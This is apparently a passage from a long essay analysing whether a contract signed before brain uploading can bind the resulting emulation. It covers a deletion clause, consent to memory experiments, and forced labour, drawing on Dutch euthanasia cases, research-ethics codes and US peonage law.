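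Euthanasia based on a directive remains very rare in the Netherlands. According to the *Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of the regional euthanasia review committees (RTE), doctors reported 10,341 cases of euthanasia in 2025, including 499 in which the patient had dementia. In 492 of these, the patient still had the capacity to make the request. The committees assessed eleven cases that year in which a directive replaced the request of a patient with advanced dementia, including four carried over from 2024.

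Doctors apply the suffering requirement strictly. Marcel Gigengack, a geriatric specialist and euthanasia consultant quoted in NL Times, says the suffering must be visible, for example in hours of crying every day. A patient who calmly watches television all day does not qualify, regardless of their directive. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia*, a study of fourteen directive-based cases, similarly found that decisions combined the patient's past wishes, present expressions and observable suffering.

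### Whether Ana's clause would qualify

The case could give the company some support, because it shows that a signed document can sometimes justify ending a life even when the person's current words contradict it, and that ambiguous wording does not necessarily invalidate the document. But almost none of the facts that protected Arends apply to Ana's emulation.

| Dutch requirement | Mrs. Cornel | Ana's emulation |
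|---|---|---|
| The person can no longer express their will | Met | Not met |
| The document asks for death in that situation | Met, as the criminal courts read it | Not met, because the clause applies when the project ends |
| Unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement | Met | Not met |
| No reasonable alternative | Met | Not met if anyone can store the emulation or run it elsewhere |
| Independent doctors give their opinion | Two did | The company decides alone |

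The Dutch criteria also protect the patient's interests in a way the clause does not. Arends had to judge whether Mrs. Cornel was suffering, and the nursing home could not have justified the procedure by saying it needed the bed. Under Ana's clause, deletion depends on when a project ends, which the company or its sponsor decides. A sponsor could cause the emulation's death by cutting the budget, without anyone considering how its life was going.

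Asscher and van de Vathorst think Dutch law is too cautious about suffering. They argue that doctors morally ought to follow a directive even if the patient seems content, because the person who wrote it should have considered that possibility and rejected it. Many people dread the idea of happily watching children's television with advanced dementia. If Asscher and van de Vathorst are right, the company no longer needs to show that the emulation is suffering. But their argument assumes that the patient can no longer weigh their own interests, which leaves only the earlier decision.

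Wijsbek and Nys explain why this matters with a comparison by the philosopher Govert den Hartogh. When Saul became Paul, he gave up his old values, so they no longer determined what was good for him. Someone who develops dementia loses sight of their values without giving them up, so those values still count. The emulation is much more like Paul. If it once accepted deletion and now rejects it, it has changed its mind, which Mrs. Cornel could no longer do.

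A harder test is an emulation in constant pain that engineers cannot relieve. Two independent doctors think deletion would be kindest, but the emulation understands all this and still refuses. Dutch law would not allow a doctor to end the life of a human patient in this position. Article 2(2) would not apply, because the patient can express their will, and the refusal would withdraw the earlier request. Dworkin and Dresser, who disagree about Margo, would both accept the refusal.

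The company might borrow the sentence from Mrs. Cornel's form and have its customers accept the risk of a later change of mind. But in that sentence the patient tells doctors not to worry too much about whether she would have changed her mind if she had been fully conscious, which nobody can know. It did not stop Mrs. Cornel from cancelling the request while she had capacity, and it could not stop the emulation from cancelling either.

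The clause could also be defended as a refusal of life support, since the emulation depends on a computer much as some patients depend on a ventilator. Wijsbek and Nys distinguish refusing treatment from asking to be killed, because treating people against their will violates their autonomy, whereas declining to kill them at their request does not. But a patient who once refused a ventilator and now asks for one would not be treated against their will, and neither would an emulation that asks the company to keep the computer on.

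### Terminating an emulation that stops working

In *Uploading Brain into Computer: Whom to Upload First?* (2018), Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy ask whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stops working because it no longer sees the value of the project. They also ask whether a contract between the original and the researchers could bind an emulation that had no part in signing it. They answer neither question, but think the answers should guide the choice of whom to upload.

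None of the Dutch criteria would make stopping work a reason to end someone's life. Deletion also wouldn't remedy the company's loss, because a deleted emulation can't finish the project or repay the $2 million. It would mainly serve as a threat. An emulation that knew it would die if it stopped would hardly be working voluntarily, so a power to delete it would undermine whatever right it had to refuse the labour clause.

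A company might have a real reason to stop an emulation that was attacking its systems or endangering people. But that is a different reason from the emulation refusing to work, and pausing it would normally deal with the danger. Feygin and colleagues worry a good deal about safety and want a first volunteer who is compassionate and averse to conflict. This preference could make the consent problem harder to notice, since an emulation strongly averse to conflict might go along with deletion because it found arguing with its operators unbearable.

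They also want volunteers to have plenty of time to withdraw before the scan. They worry that someone will regret being uploaded but find that ethical rules prevent anyone from turning the emulation off. If Ana survived and felt this way, her distress could be serious, especially if the emulation were revealing her secrets. She might reasonably ask for limits on what it published about her. But her regret would not entitle her to have it killed, just as a parent's regret about having a child does not affect the child's right to live.

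### Deletion as forgetting

The argument so far has treated deletion as death, but some emulations may not. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson imagines uploads deciding whether to make a copy that will probably fail, run out of money and lose its computer. Many would refuse because they dreaded this "death". Others would think it not much worse than getting too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only what had happened since the copying.

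Hanson expects the relaxed attitude to spread because it is profitable. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 to run and has a 10% chance of earning $20,000 before the money runs out. The average profit is then $1,000 per copy. Uploads who are willing to make such copies can use the profits to make more, so they would come to outnumber those who cannot bear the 90% chance of failure. Lenders would speed this up by looking for people with suitable values.

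Neuroscientist and philosopher Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, makes a similar argument in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. He says death is bad partly because it irreversibly stops experience and identity. An emulation that is destroyed and then restored from a backup loses only its memories since the backup. Sandberg calls such cases "partial deaths" and thinks they seem less bad.

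This is plausible for a copy that has existed for an hour and sees its own end as a lost hour. If such a copy agrees to stop, preventing it from doing so to protect its right to life would be patronising. The view is much less plausible for an emulation that has worked for ten subjective years. Even if the company kept the original scan and restarted it, the new emulation would remember signing the agreement but nothing from the following decade, including any friends it had made, which is a far greater loss than forgetting a party. Ana's clause also requires the company to destroy the data needed for a restart, so if the scan was destructive, no earlier version would survive.

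If Ana survived the scan, an earlier version of the emulation would still exist, but it would be doubtful to compare deleting the emulation to forgetting. Someone who forgets a party was there and wakes up the next morning, but Ana was at home while the emulation was in the data centre. Whether the emulation can look forward to Ana's next morning as its own depends on which of the disputed theories of identity is correct. On a biological view it cannot, and deleting it would be more like killing a twin than causing amnesia.

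Even if deletion is no worse than forgetting, it needs the consent of the copy that will be deleted. The copy must itself hold the relaxed attitude at the time of deletion. It is not enough that Ana held it when she signed, though a defender of the clause could argue otherwise. If a party guest had cheerfully agreed to take a drug that would erase her memory of the evening, but refused it a week later at the party, slipping it into her drink would still wrong her, even though she would lose only a few hours of memory.

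Under this rule, an upload who makes a copy to do an afternoon's work can no longer be sure that the copy will stop at six o'clock. If the copy changes its mind, there is a new person who needs a computer, an income and perhaps a share of the upload's property. Some uploads would therefore make fewer copies, and some useful work would not get done. Uploads could reduce the problem by setting aside money for a copy that wants to continue. A copy also starts with all the values of the upload who made it, so refusals should be uncommon among people who sincerely see deletion as forgetting. If Ana's copies kept refusing, that would suggest she had been wrong about how she would feel.

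An operator would also have to make sure that a copy genuinely accepted deletion. Hanson mentions that someone could change uploads' values by crude modification or even torture, rerunning them from the same starting point until a method worked. He does not advocate this, but he thinks someone would do it if it were effective. If a copy calmly agreed to deletion after a thousand such reruns, its agreement would be very poor evidence of what it originally wanted.

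### Deletion and indefinite pause

Pausing the emulation would free the company's computer, and someone could still restart the emulation if a court later found the deletion clause invalid.

The company's budget is a much better reason to pause an emulation than to delete it. Suppose running the emulation costs $50,000 a year and storing it costs $500 a year. At a 2% return after inflation, a $25,000 fund would pay for storage indefinitely, while running it indefinitely would take $2.5 million. These figures are invented, but storage would probably be much cheaper than running. A company that had spent $2 million on a scan could hardly claim that it had to delete the emulation because it couldn't afford another $25,000.

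If operators could pause an emulation and engineers had a realistic chance of repairing it, deleting it would rarely meet the Dutch requirement that there be no reasonable alternative, even if it had lost capacity and was suffering. Sandberg, however, is unsure whether researchers could acceptably store emulations damaged by early scans while trying to make a better version. He thinks people would have a duty to care for these damaged emulations.

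For an emulation that wants to live, an indefinite pause may be no better than deletion. It would not feel the years passing, but its friends would grow old and its skills would go out of date. If the company went bankrupt or lost interest, the emulation might never run again. Someone independent should therefore hold the data and the storage fund, with a duty to restart the emulation on a set date or once there is money to run it.

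Even a pause with a restart date needs a justification if the emulation objects. Switching someone off for a year against their will is a serious wrong, though a smaller one than killing them. Before doing so, the company should let the emulation earn its own running costs, move to another operator or run more slowly. At a tenth of the speed, it might need about a tenth of the computing power.

Some emulations might prefer deletion to storage. Hanson warns that thieves who obtained a single copy of an upload could run millions of copies and torture them into working. A stored emulation cannot protect itself or find out who has its data. Someone who feared this more than death could sensibly ask for deletion when the project ended, and storing them anyway would expose them to that risk. The company should therefore ask the emulation which it prefers before the project ends, while it can still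 answer.

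## Experiments on the emulation and the right to withdraw

The experiments clause has far more precedents than the deletion clause, because people have been volunteering for research and changing their minds for decades. Research ethics rules nearly always let them withdraw. If those rules cover Ana's emulation, it can refuse the memory trials whatever she signed. But bioethicists disagree about whether someone can give up the right to withdraw in advance, and an emulation cannot walk out of the building, as human participants normally do when they leave a trial.

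### What the research codes require

*The Nuremberg Code*, the best-known code for experiments on humans, gives subjects a narrower right to withdraw than people often suppose. American judges set it out in 1947 in their judgment on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Point 9 lets subjects end an experiment if they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to them, so boredom alone is not enough. Point 10 separately requires the scientist in charge to be ready to stop if continuing is likely to cause injury, disability or death.

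An emulation could rely on point 9 of the Nuremberg Code if it found the memory trials unbearable, since the test is how things seem to the subject, but not if it merely preferred to do something else. The company might also prevent the emulation from reaching the required state by resetting its fatigue or dulling its distress. Point 1 would help the emulation more, because it requires subjects to be "so situated as to be able to exercise free power of choice". It is hard to claim this for someone whose whole environment belongs to the experimenter.

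Later codes dropped the condition that continuing must seem impossible. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association last revised in October 2024, researchers must tell participants that they can withdraw consent at any time without reprisal. Under the main American rules, known as the Common Rule, consent forms must state that a subject "may discontinue participation at any time without penalty or loss of benefits" to which they are otherwise entitled (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015). The current version keeps this requirement at 45 CFR 46.116(b)(8). Participants do not have to explain why they are leaving, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *346. Consent and Early Withdrawal or Cessation of Participation*.

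Section 46.116 also bars consent forms from including exculpatory language that makes subjects waive, or appear to waive, any of their legal rights. OHRP and FDA, two American agencies that oversee research on people, quote this rule in their draft guidance. A form in which Ana gave up the right to leave would probably break the rule.

However, the Common Rule might not protect her emulation. It covers research that the federal government runs or funds, and it defines a human subject as a living individual. It might therefore not cover trials that a company paid for itself, or an emulation whose original died in the scan.

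Some researchers who simulate brains already assume that no limits apply. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Jung and colleagues that simulated brain networks in Parkinson's disease. Jung and colleagues remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike interventions on people, have no limitations. That was harmless if, as seems very likely, their simulation was not conscious, but the same attitude would be dangerous in a laboratory that ran Ana.

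In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a more cautious default for emulated animals, which he calls a principle of analogy. Researchers should assume that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the original animal and treat it accordingly. If they extended this principle to people, they would give Ana's emulation the same right to leave as any human volunteer.

### Whether a participant can waive the right

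Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, point out that even without research ethics codes, ordinary law would prevent researchers from physically forcing a participant to finish a trial. The codes add protection from penalties for leaving. Someone who waives the right to withdraw might therefore be agreeing to accept a penalty if they leave, or agreeing that they cannot leave at all.

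In *Research Participation and the Right to Withdraw*, Edwards (2005) argues that competent adults who have consented to research should not necessarily keep an unconditional right to leave. In her view, consent involves some commitment to the research, and people who drop out can make the results less reliable. She later suggested writing this commitment into a contract. Researchers could then penalise participants for leaving on a whim, but not when leaving was in their best interests.

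Edwards's view requires somebody to decide which departures are whims, and participants who expect an unsympathetic hearing may stay in a trial that is harming them. Even if Edwards is right, the emulation should be able to leave without penalty, because it has an obvious interest in keeping its memory intact.

Chwang (2008) goes further in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*. He imagines a safe drug so expensive that researchers cannot afford to lose a single participant. Each person takes the drug and wears a clip on one finger for five minutes. The study cannot go ahead without a guarantee that nobody will remove the clip. Chwang thinks participants are morally permitted to give that guarantee by waiving their right to withdraw.

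His argument starts from a presumption that people can give up their rights. You have a right to sleep in on Saturday, but you can give it up by agreeing to help at a soup kitchen. Forbidding this to protect people's autonomy takes away one of their choices, and can leave them worse off if the study would have benefited them.

Chwang then argues that research is not an exception. A waiver is not necessarily exploitative if participants get enough in return. Much research involves no intimate contact with anyone's body, and we let people make other irreversible decisions, such as agreeing to an amputation. He also thinks that waiving the right is unlike selling oneself into slavery, because participants give up only a few freedoms for a limited time.

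Others, including the philosopher Terrance McConnell, hold that the right is inalienable, meaning that nobody can waive it. Probably the best argument for their view is Schaefer and Wertheimer's comparison with the minimum wage. If workers could agree to less, employers would hire only those who agreed, and the minimum would protect nobody. Researchers could likewise require a waiver from everyone who joined a trial, since participants do not usually negotiate consent forms.

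Chwang answers this kind of worry by arguing that researchers struggle to recruit, while most participants can easily do without the trial, so participants can refuse harsh terms. This seems right for a healthy student considering a five-minute study. But Chwang makes an exception for people whose last hope of treatment is a trial, and a dying customer of a scanning company is in much the same position.

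Schaefer and Wertheimer leave open whether participants should ever be able to accept a penalty for withdrawing. They reject the popular explanation for ruling such penalties out, which is that research requires continual consent. A furniture maker who agrees to deliver 500 beds to a new hotel by 1 June or pay a penalty may finish them only because of the penalty, yet hardly anyone thinks the contract should be illegal. If continual consent ruled out penalties in research, it would rule them out here too.

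This is a good objection to the claim that continual consent forbids every penalty. But it does not show that researchers can continue without consent, because the hotel cannot force the furniture maker to keep working. The emulation therefore needs a further argument only to avoid a penalty for stopping the memory trials.

Schaefer and Wertheimer offer five reasons for protecting participants from penalties. The table applies each of them to the memory trials.

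| Reason | In an ordinary trial | In a memory trial on the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal information | Researchers know more about the risks | Researchers may also know what they changed when the emulation does not |
| Uncertainty | Participants cannot foresee how burdensome the trial will feel | Early emulations have nobody else's experience to draw on |
| Unequal ability to hedge | Researchers can recruit spare participants, but participants cannot spread their risk | The company can keep saved copies, which the emulation does not control |
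| Bodily integrity | People's bodies deserve more protection than their property | The trial alters the emulation's own mind |
| Public trust | Mistreating participants discourages others | Mistreating early emulations could turn people against the whole field |

All five reasons apply at least as strongly to the emulation as to an ordinary participant. Feygin and colleagues make a similar point about trust, arguing that the wellbeing of the first people uploaded will affect public opinion and how easily later research can proceed.

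Schaefer and Wertheimer think the case against penalties is weakest for tasks such as a questionnaire after treatment has ended. Researchers might ask participants for a deposit and return it once the participants complete the questionnaire. If the emulation finished a memory trial voluntarily, the company could reasonably ask for a similar small deposit.

Even if Chwang is right, Ana's original agreement does not help the company. He assumes that participants keep the right to withdraw when nobody mentions withdrawal, and he distinguishes this case from trials in which researchers tell participants that they cannot withdraw. Ana's experiments clause does not mention withdrawal, so her emulation can leave.

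The company would have a better argument if she had added a sentence waiving the right to withdraw, but memory trials are very different from wearing a finger clip. Chwang accepts that research would be like slavery if it lasted for the rest of a participant's life and severely restricted what they could do, and he thinks such research is impermissible. Trials that continued until the company erased the emulation would come close to this.

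### When participants cannot simply leave

The usual exception to the right to withdraw covers trials in which leaving might endanger the participant's health or someone else's. Animal-organ transplants are the hardest example, because a pig's organ might carry a virus that could spread from the recipient to other people, perhaps years later. In 2007 Monique Spillman and Robert Sade proposed that recipients should have to waive the right to withdraw from lifelong surveillance. Chwang notes that they compared the waiver to a Ulysses contract.

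Some trials now include lifelong monitoring. In 2025 surgeons began transplanting gene-edited pig kidneys in a trial sponsored by United Therapeutics, which plans to follow recipients for life and check them for animal infections. This plan does not compel recipients to attend follow-up visits, and American rules still require researchers to tell participants that they can discontinue.

Infection trials raise the problem over a shorter period. In 2021 British researchers deliberately infected young adults with the virus that causes COVID-19 and kept them in quarantine for at least two weeks. A volunteer who changed their mind on the third day could reasonably refuse any more nasal swabs. But they might infect other passengers on the bus home, so there is a good argument for keeping them in isolation until they are no longer infectious.

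These examples justify only restrictions that protect other people. The emulation endangers nobody by refusing a memory trial. If an earlier trial had made it violent, its operators could keep it away from systems it might damage until engineers reversed the change, but they could not use the danger they had caused to justify continuing the research.

#### Data that researchers have already collected

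Schaefer and Wertheimer doubt that the right to withdraw lets participants take back data or tissue samples after a trial. They think bodily integrity protects the body, not information about it, and that tissue loses this protection once it leaves the body, as hair does when it is cut. They accept that people may have other reasons to control their data, such as privacy.

Recalling material can also be impractical. *Right to withdraw consent from biobank research* (2025) examines what withdrawal means for stored samples and data in Europe. The question in its subtitle is whether the right is weak and "wrapped in empty promises". Stem cells are an especially close comparison to emulations. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) describes cell lines that laboratories can grow indefinitely, send around the world and turn into many other products. Once a line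 has spread, the donor cannot realistically get it back.

A saved state of the emulation could spread just as easily. But unlike a cell line or a lock of hair, it contains everything needed to start a conscious person who remembers being Ana. Schaefer and Wertheimer's argument therefore works for a table of reaction times but not for a saved state. The company could keep the reaction times after the emulation withdrew, because keeping them would not put anyone through another trial.

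Ana might have signed away her claim to the saved states. The US guidance *"Exculpatory Language" in Informed Consent* (OPRR, 1996) objects to similar wording about tissue. In one of its examples of forbidden language, participants donate all their blood, urine and tissue samples to the government and relinquish their rights in them. Giving up every claim to a copy of one's mind would be a much greater concession.

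### What withdrawal would include

*The right to withdraw* (2008), an article for people who run clinical trials, discusses what should happen once a participant decides to leave and whether researchers can request some final tests. A human participant can go home even if these questions have no clear answer, but an emulation would still be on the company's hardware. Its right to withdraw would be worth very little unless someone specified what the company had to do after the emulation withdrew.

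#### Stopping the trial

The company would first have to stop the trial quickly. If the emulation runs ten times as fast as a biological brain, a technician's half-hour delay would last five hours for it. The emulation therefore needs a control that stops the experiment automatically and that researchers cannot disable.

Sometimes an immediate stop would be dangerous, for example if researchers had removed one memory and not yet restored those connected to it. Schaefer and Wertheimer mention someone who volunteers to help a friend move a bureau, and who was free to refuse at the start but should not let go halfway down the stairs. The researchers might similarly need to finish a repair before stopping. This would justify completing the step that made the emulation safe, but not the rest of the experiment.

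The company would also have to leave the emulation's memory of refusing intact. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an emulation that a company called OpenMind builds from the averaged brain scans of thousands of eager volunteers. When Emma makes choices the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It also rolls her back to productive states, such as one in which she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

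Emma's case is worse than that of Ana's emulation in one respect, because none of the volunteers who agreed to the scans is Emma. But the rollbacks would work just as well against Ana's emulation. If it refused a trial at noon, the company could restore its state from eleven o'clock, before it refused, and claim that Ana's consent still applied. But restoring the earlier state is itself an alteration of memory. The emulation refused such alterations at noon, so the company would have to ignore that refusal in order to erase it.

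#### Continued running

The company's best argument would be that running the emulation is the experimental treatment, so once the emulation withdraws, the company may switch it off. Schaefer and Wertheimer think that stopping the experimental treatment when someone leaves a trial is not a penalty, because participants are not otherwise entitled to the treatment.

People with brain implants have faced a milder version of this. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. The manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money, and participants were expected to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband tried to buy hers, but she eventually had to give it up and later described losing a part of herself. Second Sight, which made retinal implants for blind people, ran into financial trouble around 2020 and left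 users with devices it no longer supported.

Leggett's case shows that returning someone to how they were before a trial can be a serious loss, even if the researchers never promised to continue. Leggett had an earlier life to return to, but the emulation has none, so switching it off would not restore it to its previous condition. If refusing a trial meant being switched off, the right to refuse would also be useless, because any emulation that wanted to live would have to accept every trial.

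The company's argument would also justify actions that are wrong. Suppose surgeons saved a patient's life with an experimental heart pump, and the patient then refused to take part in a memory study. The surgeons could not justify switching off the pump by saying that they were merely stopping an experimental treatment, because a conscious person's claim to stay alive does not depend on remaining useful to research.

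Feygin and colleagues want lifelong support in place for the people selected for uploading. That would protect the emulation if it left the trial or if the sponsor ran out of money, as Leggett's did. Keeping Ana's emulation running indefinitely would require a $2.5 million fund, which is more than the scan cost. The emulation could reduce the amount needed by earning its own living, but the company should have the money before it starts a trial, because it cannot know then who will withdraw.

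#### Control of saved states

Finally, the emulation would need some control over its saved states. Otherwise the company could respect its refusal but keep starting copies from the previous day until one agreed to take part.

The simplest rule is that nobody may start a saved state without the permission of the emulation it came from. The emulation might want to keep one as a backup in case the hardware fails and have the rest erased. Researchers would lose a useful comparison between the emulation before and after a trial, but they could still study recordings they had already made.

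If Ana survives, she also has a claim to control the original scan, because it contains all her memories. Feygin and colleagues write that the first people uploaded would have "no secrets from their life up to the point of uploading". Ana and the emulation should each be able to stop others from running or examining the scan. But Ana should not be able to erase it if it is the emulation's only backup.

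Two emulations might also disagree about a trial. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press release about Sandberg's paper, reports that he asks what happens if someone "kills" one version of an emulation but leaves others running. Whatever the answer, a trial affects the emulation that undergoes it, so one could stay in the study while the other left. The one that stayed could not permit researchers to use the other's saved states.

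These protections would be hard to enforce while the company held the only copies. The emulation could move to another operator if several were available. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that competing institutions are more likely to protect emulations than a single central one. But each move creates another opportunity for someone to steal or secretly keep a copy. An independent custodian could hold the saved states while the emulation chose who ran it.

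### Consent from a review committee

Rothblatt suggests a way to start experiments that does not depend on her claim that a person and their mindclone are the same. Nobody can consent to being born, so somebody else has to decide for them. Parents can consent to experimental treatment for a newborn, and she thinks a review committee could do the same for a mindclone. The committee would have to act in the mindclone's best interests and not be mainly concerned with the experiment's success.

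Researchers would build the mindclone in stages. They would start with software that could reason, then add feelings with no self to experience them, and then the original person's memories. Finally, they would connect the parts to produce consciousness, at first partially and briefly. If their instruments detected a serious problem, they would put the mindclone into "sleep-mode".

Rothblatt compares this to drug trials, which begin with very small doses. This is a sensible way to limit suffering, but a mind that wakes for a minute might never wake again, unlike a volunteer who takes a small dose and goes home. The plan also assumes that pain cannot make anyone suffer until there is a self to feel it. Rothblatt draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thinks most animals cannot suffer in this sense either. Many people would want better evidence for that assumption before relying on it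 to test feelings.

Her proposal also gives review committees an unusual role. In the United States they normally approve studies, while a legally authorised representative consents for someone who cannot. The regulations allow this representative to be a body as well as an individual, so a committee could serve if the law authorised it. A different committee should approve the study, because otherwise the emulation would lose a safeguard that other participants have.

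The committee's authority, like a parent's, would end once the emulation could decide for itself. The committee could have authorised waking Ana's emulation, but not running memory trials on it against its wishes.

The committee's power might end even earlier. When children are old enough to have a view, American rules generally require researchers to obtain their agreement as well as their parents' permission. The main exception is for research that may directly benefit the child's health and offers something unavailable elsewhere. The memory trials are for the company's benefit, so that exception would not cover them. By the same standard, researchers should stop if an emulation says "stop", even if it cannot yet weigh a complicated decision.

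A committee would be more useful for an emulation that could not communicate at all. Sandberg told Gizmodo that emulations might have rights but be unable to express their wishes. Someone else would then have to decide whether to repair, pause or keep running them, and an independent committee would be a much better choice than the company.

But the company should not be able to extend the committee's authority by keeping an emulation unfinished. Suppose engineers knew that one more connection would let the emulation speak, and left the connection out so that the committee could keep consenting for it. That would be like sedating a patient who was about to refuse an operation and then asking a relative to sign the form.

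## Labour agreements, debt and forced work

The labour clause gives the company its best chance of binding the emulation, because it contains a promise. But even if a court accepted that the emulation is Ana and that she signed freely with full information, the company could not force it to work. For more than a century, American courts have refused to let employers compel people to work off a debt, even when the worker was clearly the person who had signed.

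### The Thirteenth Amendment and the Peonage Act

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution (1865) forbids slavery and involuntary servitude, except as punishment for a crime. In 1867 Congress passed the Peonage Act, which makes it a crime to hold anyone in peonage, that is, to compel them to work off a debt. The Act also cancels any state law that enforces "the voluntary or involuntary service or labor of any persons as peons".

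Because of the word "voluntary", the company cannot defend itself by showing that Ana volunteered. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why in *Clyatt v. United States* (1905). Samuel Clyatt had gone from Georgia to Florida, used theft warrants as an excuse to seize two men, Will Gordon and Mose Ridley, and taken them back by force to work off a debt. The court said that voluntary and involuntary peonage differ only in how they begin. In voluntary peonage the debtor agrees to serve the creditor, and in involuntary peonage the law imposes the service, but in neither can the debtor stop before paying. Someone who merely agrees to work off a debt is not a peon, because they can break the agreement at any time and owe damages like anyone else who breaks a contract.

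Clyatt himself won because prosecutors had charged him with returning the men to peonage, and the majority found no evidence that they had been peons before.

Six years later, in *Bailey v. Alabama*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the principle to a worker who had signed a contract. Alonzo Bailey had agreed to work for a year at $12 a month and received $15 in advance. His employer would withhold $1.25 a month, so repaying the advance would take the whole year. He left after a little over a month. Under Alabama law, quitting without repaying an advance counted as evidence that the worker had intended fraud from the start, and the state's courts did not let defendants testify about their unspoken intentions. The jury convicted Bailey, who faced a $30 fine and costs, or 136 days of hard labour if he could not pay.

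The court struck down the rule about evidence because its natural effect was to punish people for quitting. Bailey's contract made him liable for his employer's loss, "but not to enforced labor". If workers could sign away this protection, employers could get round the Thirteenth Amendment by giving every worker an advance.

Justice Holmes dissented. He argued that the state should prohibit unfair labour contracts, but he saw no reason why it should not "throw its weight on the side of performance" when a contract is fair. His argument is probably the best short statement of the company's position. The U.S. Supreme Court answered it in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), a case about an illiterate Florida labourer who had taken a $5 advance and not worked it off. He pleaded guilty without a lawyer under a law much like Alabama's, and a judge sentenced him to a $100 fine or sixty days in jail.

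Justice Jackson, writing for the majority, explained why even a fair contract should not remove a worker's right to leave. Workers defend themselves against long hours, low pay and bad treatment mainly by changing employers. If they cannot leave, they have no way to get better conditions and the employer has no reason to offer them. Forced labour also drives down conditions for everyone who competes with it. The court therefore held that no debt justifies suspending the right to be free from compulsory service, and that a state may not command such service "even if it was voluntarily contracted for".

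The rule makes no exception for large debts, so being owed $2 million rather than $5 would not exempt the company. Such an exception would be odd, since a larger debt would hold the worker for longer.

A better objection is that these laws protect persons, and no court has ruled that an emulation is one. If it isn't, the Peonage Act may not apply. But something that is not a legal person cannot owe money or be party to a contract either. The company would then be relying on its ownership of the computer rather than on Ana's signature.

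### The sailors' exception

The company's best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Baldwin* (1897). Four sailors had signed on to the *Arago* in San Francisco for a voyage to Washington State, Valparaíso and whatever foreign ports the captain chose after that. They disliked the work and left the ship in Oregon. A justice of the peace jailed them for sixteen days until the ship was ready to sail, and a marshal then put them back on board. They refused to work, and the authorities in San Francisco arrested them again.

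The court favoured the view that servitude is involuntary only if the worker never agreed to it, rather than as soon as the worker wants to stop. Someone who knowingly agreed to serve for a fixed time, or even for life, would not be in involuntary servitude, though the contract might still be void or unenforceable for other reasons. On this reading, Ana's agreement would settle the constitutional question.

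The court also ruled against the sailors for a narrower reason: sailors' contracts had been exceptional since ancient times. A crew that deserts at a critical moment can strand a ship or endanger everyone aboard. The court said the American public would not tolerate criminal punishment of ordinary workers for breaking a contract. The narrower reason has lasted better. In *Clyatt*, eight years later, the court mentioned sailors as a possible exception but held that a debtor's agreement does not make compulsory service lawful.

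Justice Harlan, dissenting in the sailors' case, cited a Massachusetts decision, *Parsons v. Trask*, about a woman who had agreed to serve a man and his "executors and assigns" for five years. The contract let the master decide what she would do, where and for whom. The Massachusetts court called this a contract for servitude and asked why ten years or a lifetime would not be lawful if five years were. Ana's clause is for ten years, and would be especially close to the contract in *Parsons* if the company could sell its rights under the clause to another operator.

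Thayer (2024), in *Fugitive Slave / Fugitive Sailor*, describes the ruling as a low point in the decline of post-Civil War ideas about free labour. Congress abolished imprisonment for desertion in the Seamen's Act of 1915.

The safety concern still has some force. An emulation that is steering a ship or monitoring a patient should not stop without warning, any more than a human pilot should walk out during a landing. This could justify making it finish a shift or hand over to someone else, but not making it work for ten years.

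The court also compared sailors to children, reasoning that they lacked the full responsibility of ordinary adults and needed protection. A company that made the same argument about Ana would cast doubt on her ability to sign the agreement.

### What an employer can still enforce

If the emulation has a valid contract and refuses to work, the company can sue for damages, but these might be much smaller than the $2 million debt. Suppose the emulation's wage is $150,000 a year and an equally good replacement costs $165,000. The company loses $15,000 a year, or $150,000 over ten years, and less if wages fall. It could also recover the cost of the scan if the agreement makes that a separate debt.

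The company could not get an order for specific performance. Section 367 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* says that courts will not specifically enforce a promise of personal service. The reasons in its commentary are that forcing people to keep working together after they have fallen out is undesirable, that judges cannot easily tell whether someone is working properly, and that the order might amount to involuntary servitude.

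The first two reasons are weaker for emulations, because the company could isolate an unwilling worker and use software to record everything it did. But these measures would only make compulsion easier to carry out. They wouldn't solve the problem raised in *Pollock*, where the court quoted the historian Albert Bushnell Hart, who thought nobody was wise enough to invent a way of compelling people to perform labour contracts without "the principle of bondage".

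Courts can sometimes stop a worker from joining a rival. In the English case *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), the opera singer Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing for three months at Benjamin Lumley's theatre and nowhere else. A competitor, Frederick Gye, offered her more money. The Lord Chancellor could not make her sing for Lumley, but he ordered her not to sing for Gye. He admitted that this might lead her to keep her agreement with Lumley.

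An order like this would put far more pressure on an emulation that pays for its own computer out of its wages. If it may work only for the company, it must go back or stop running. Under Section 367, courts should not grant such an order if it would probably force the worker back into a personal working relationship that nobody should have to continue, or leave them without other reasonable means of making a living.

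Section 2855 of California's Labor Code also prevents anyone from enforcing a service contract against an employee more than seven years after the work begins. Olivia de Havilland relied on this rule against Warner Bros. in 1944. The studio had suspended her whenever she refused a role and added the lost time to the end of her contract. A California court held that the limit was seven calendar years, so the studio could not use the suspensions to hold her to the contract for longer.

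Counting calendar years protected de Havilland, but it would not protect an emulation running at ten times human speed, which could work for seventy subjective years before the limit applied. The rule exists to stop an employer from taking too much of someone's life, so for emulations it should count subjective years. Ana's labour clause would then be three years too long.

### International rules on forced labour

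Most countries have also accepted the International Labour Organization's Forced Labour Convention (1930), whose definition of forced labour depends on what happens to the worker as well as on what they signed. It covers work exacted "under the menace of any penalty" for which the worker has not volunteered. The convention makes exceptions for compulsory military service, convict labour under certain conditions, emergencies and a few civic duties, but not for repaying a private company.

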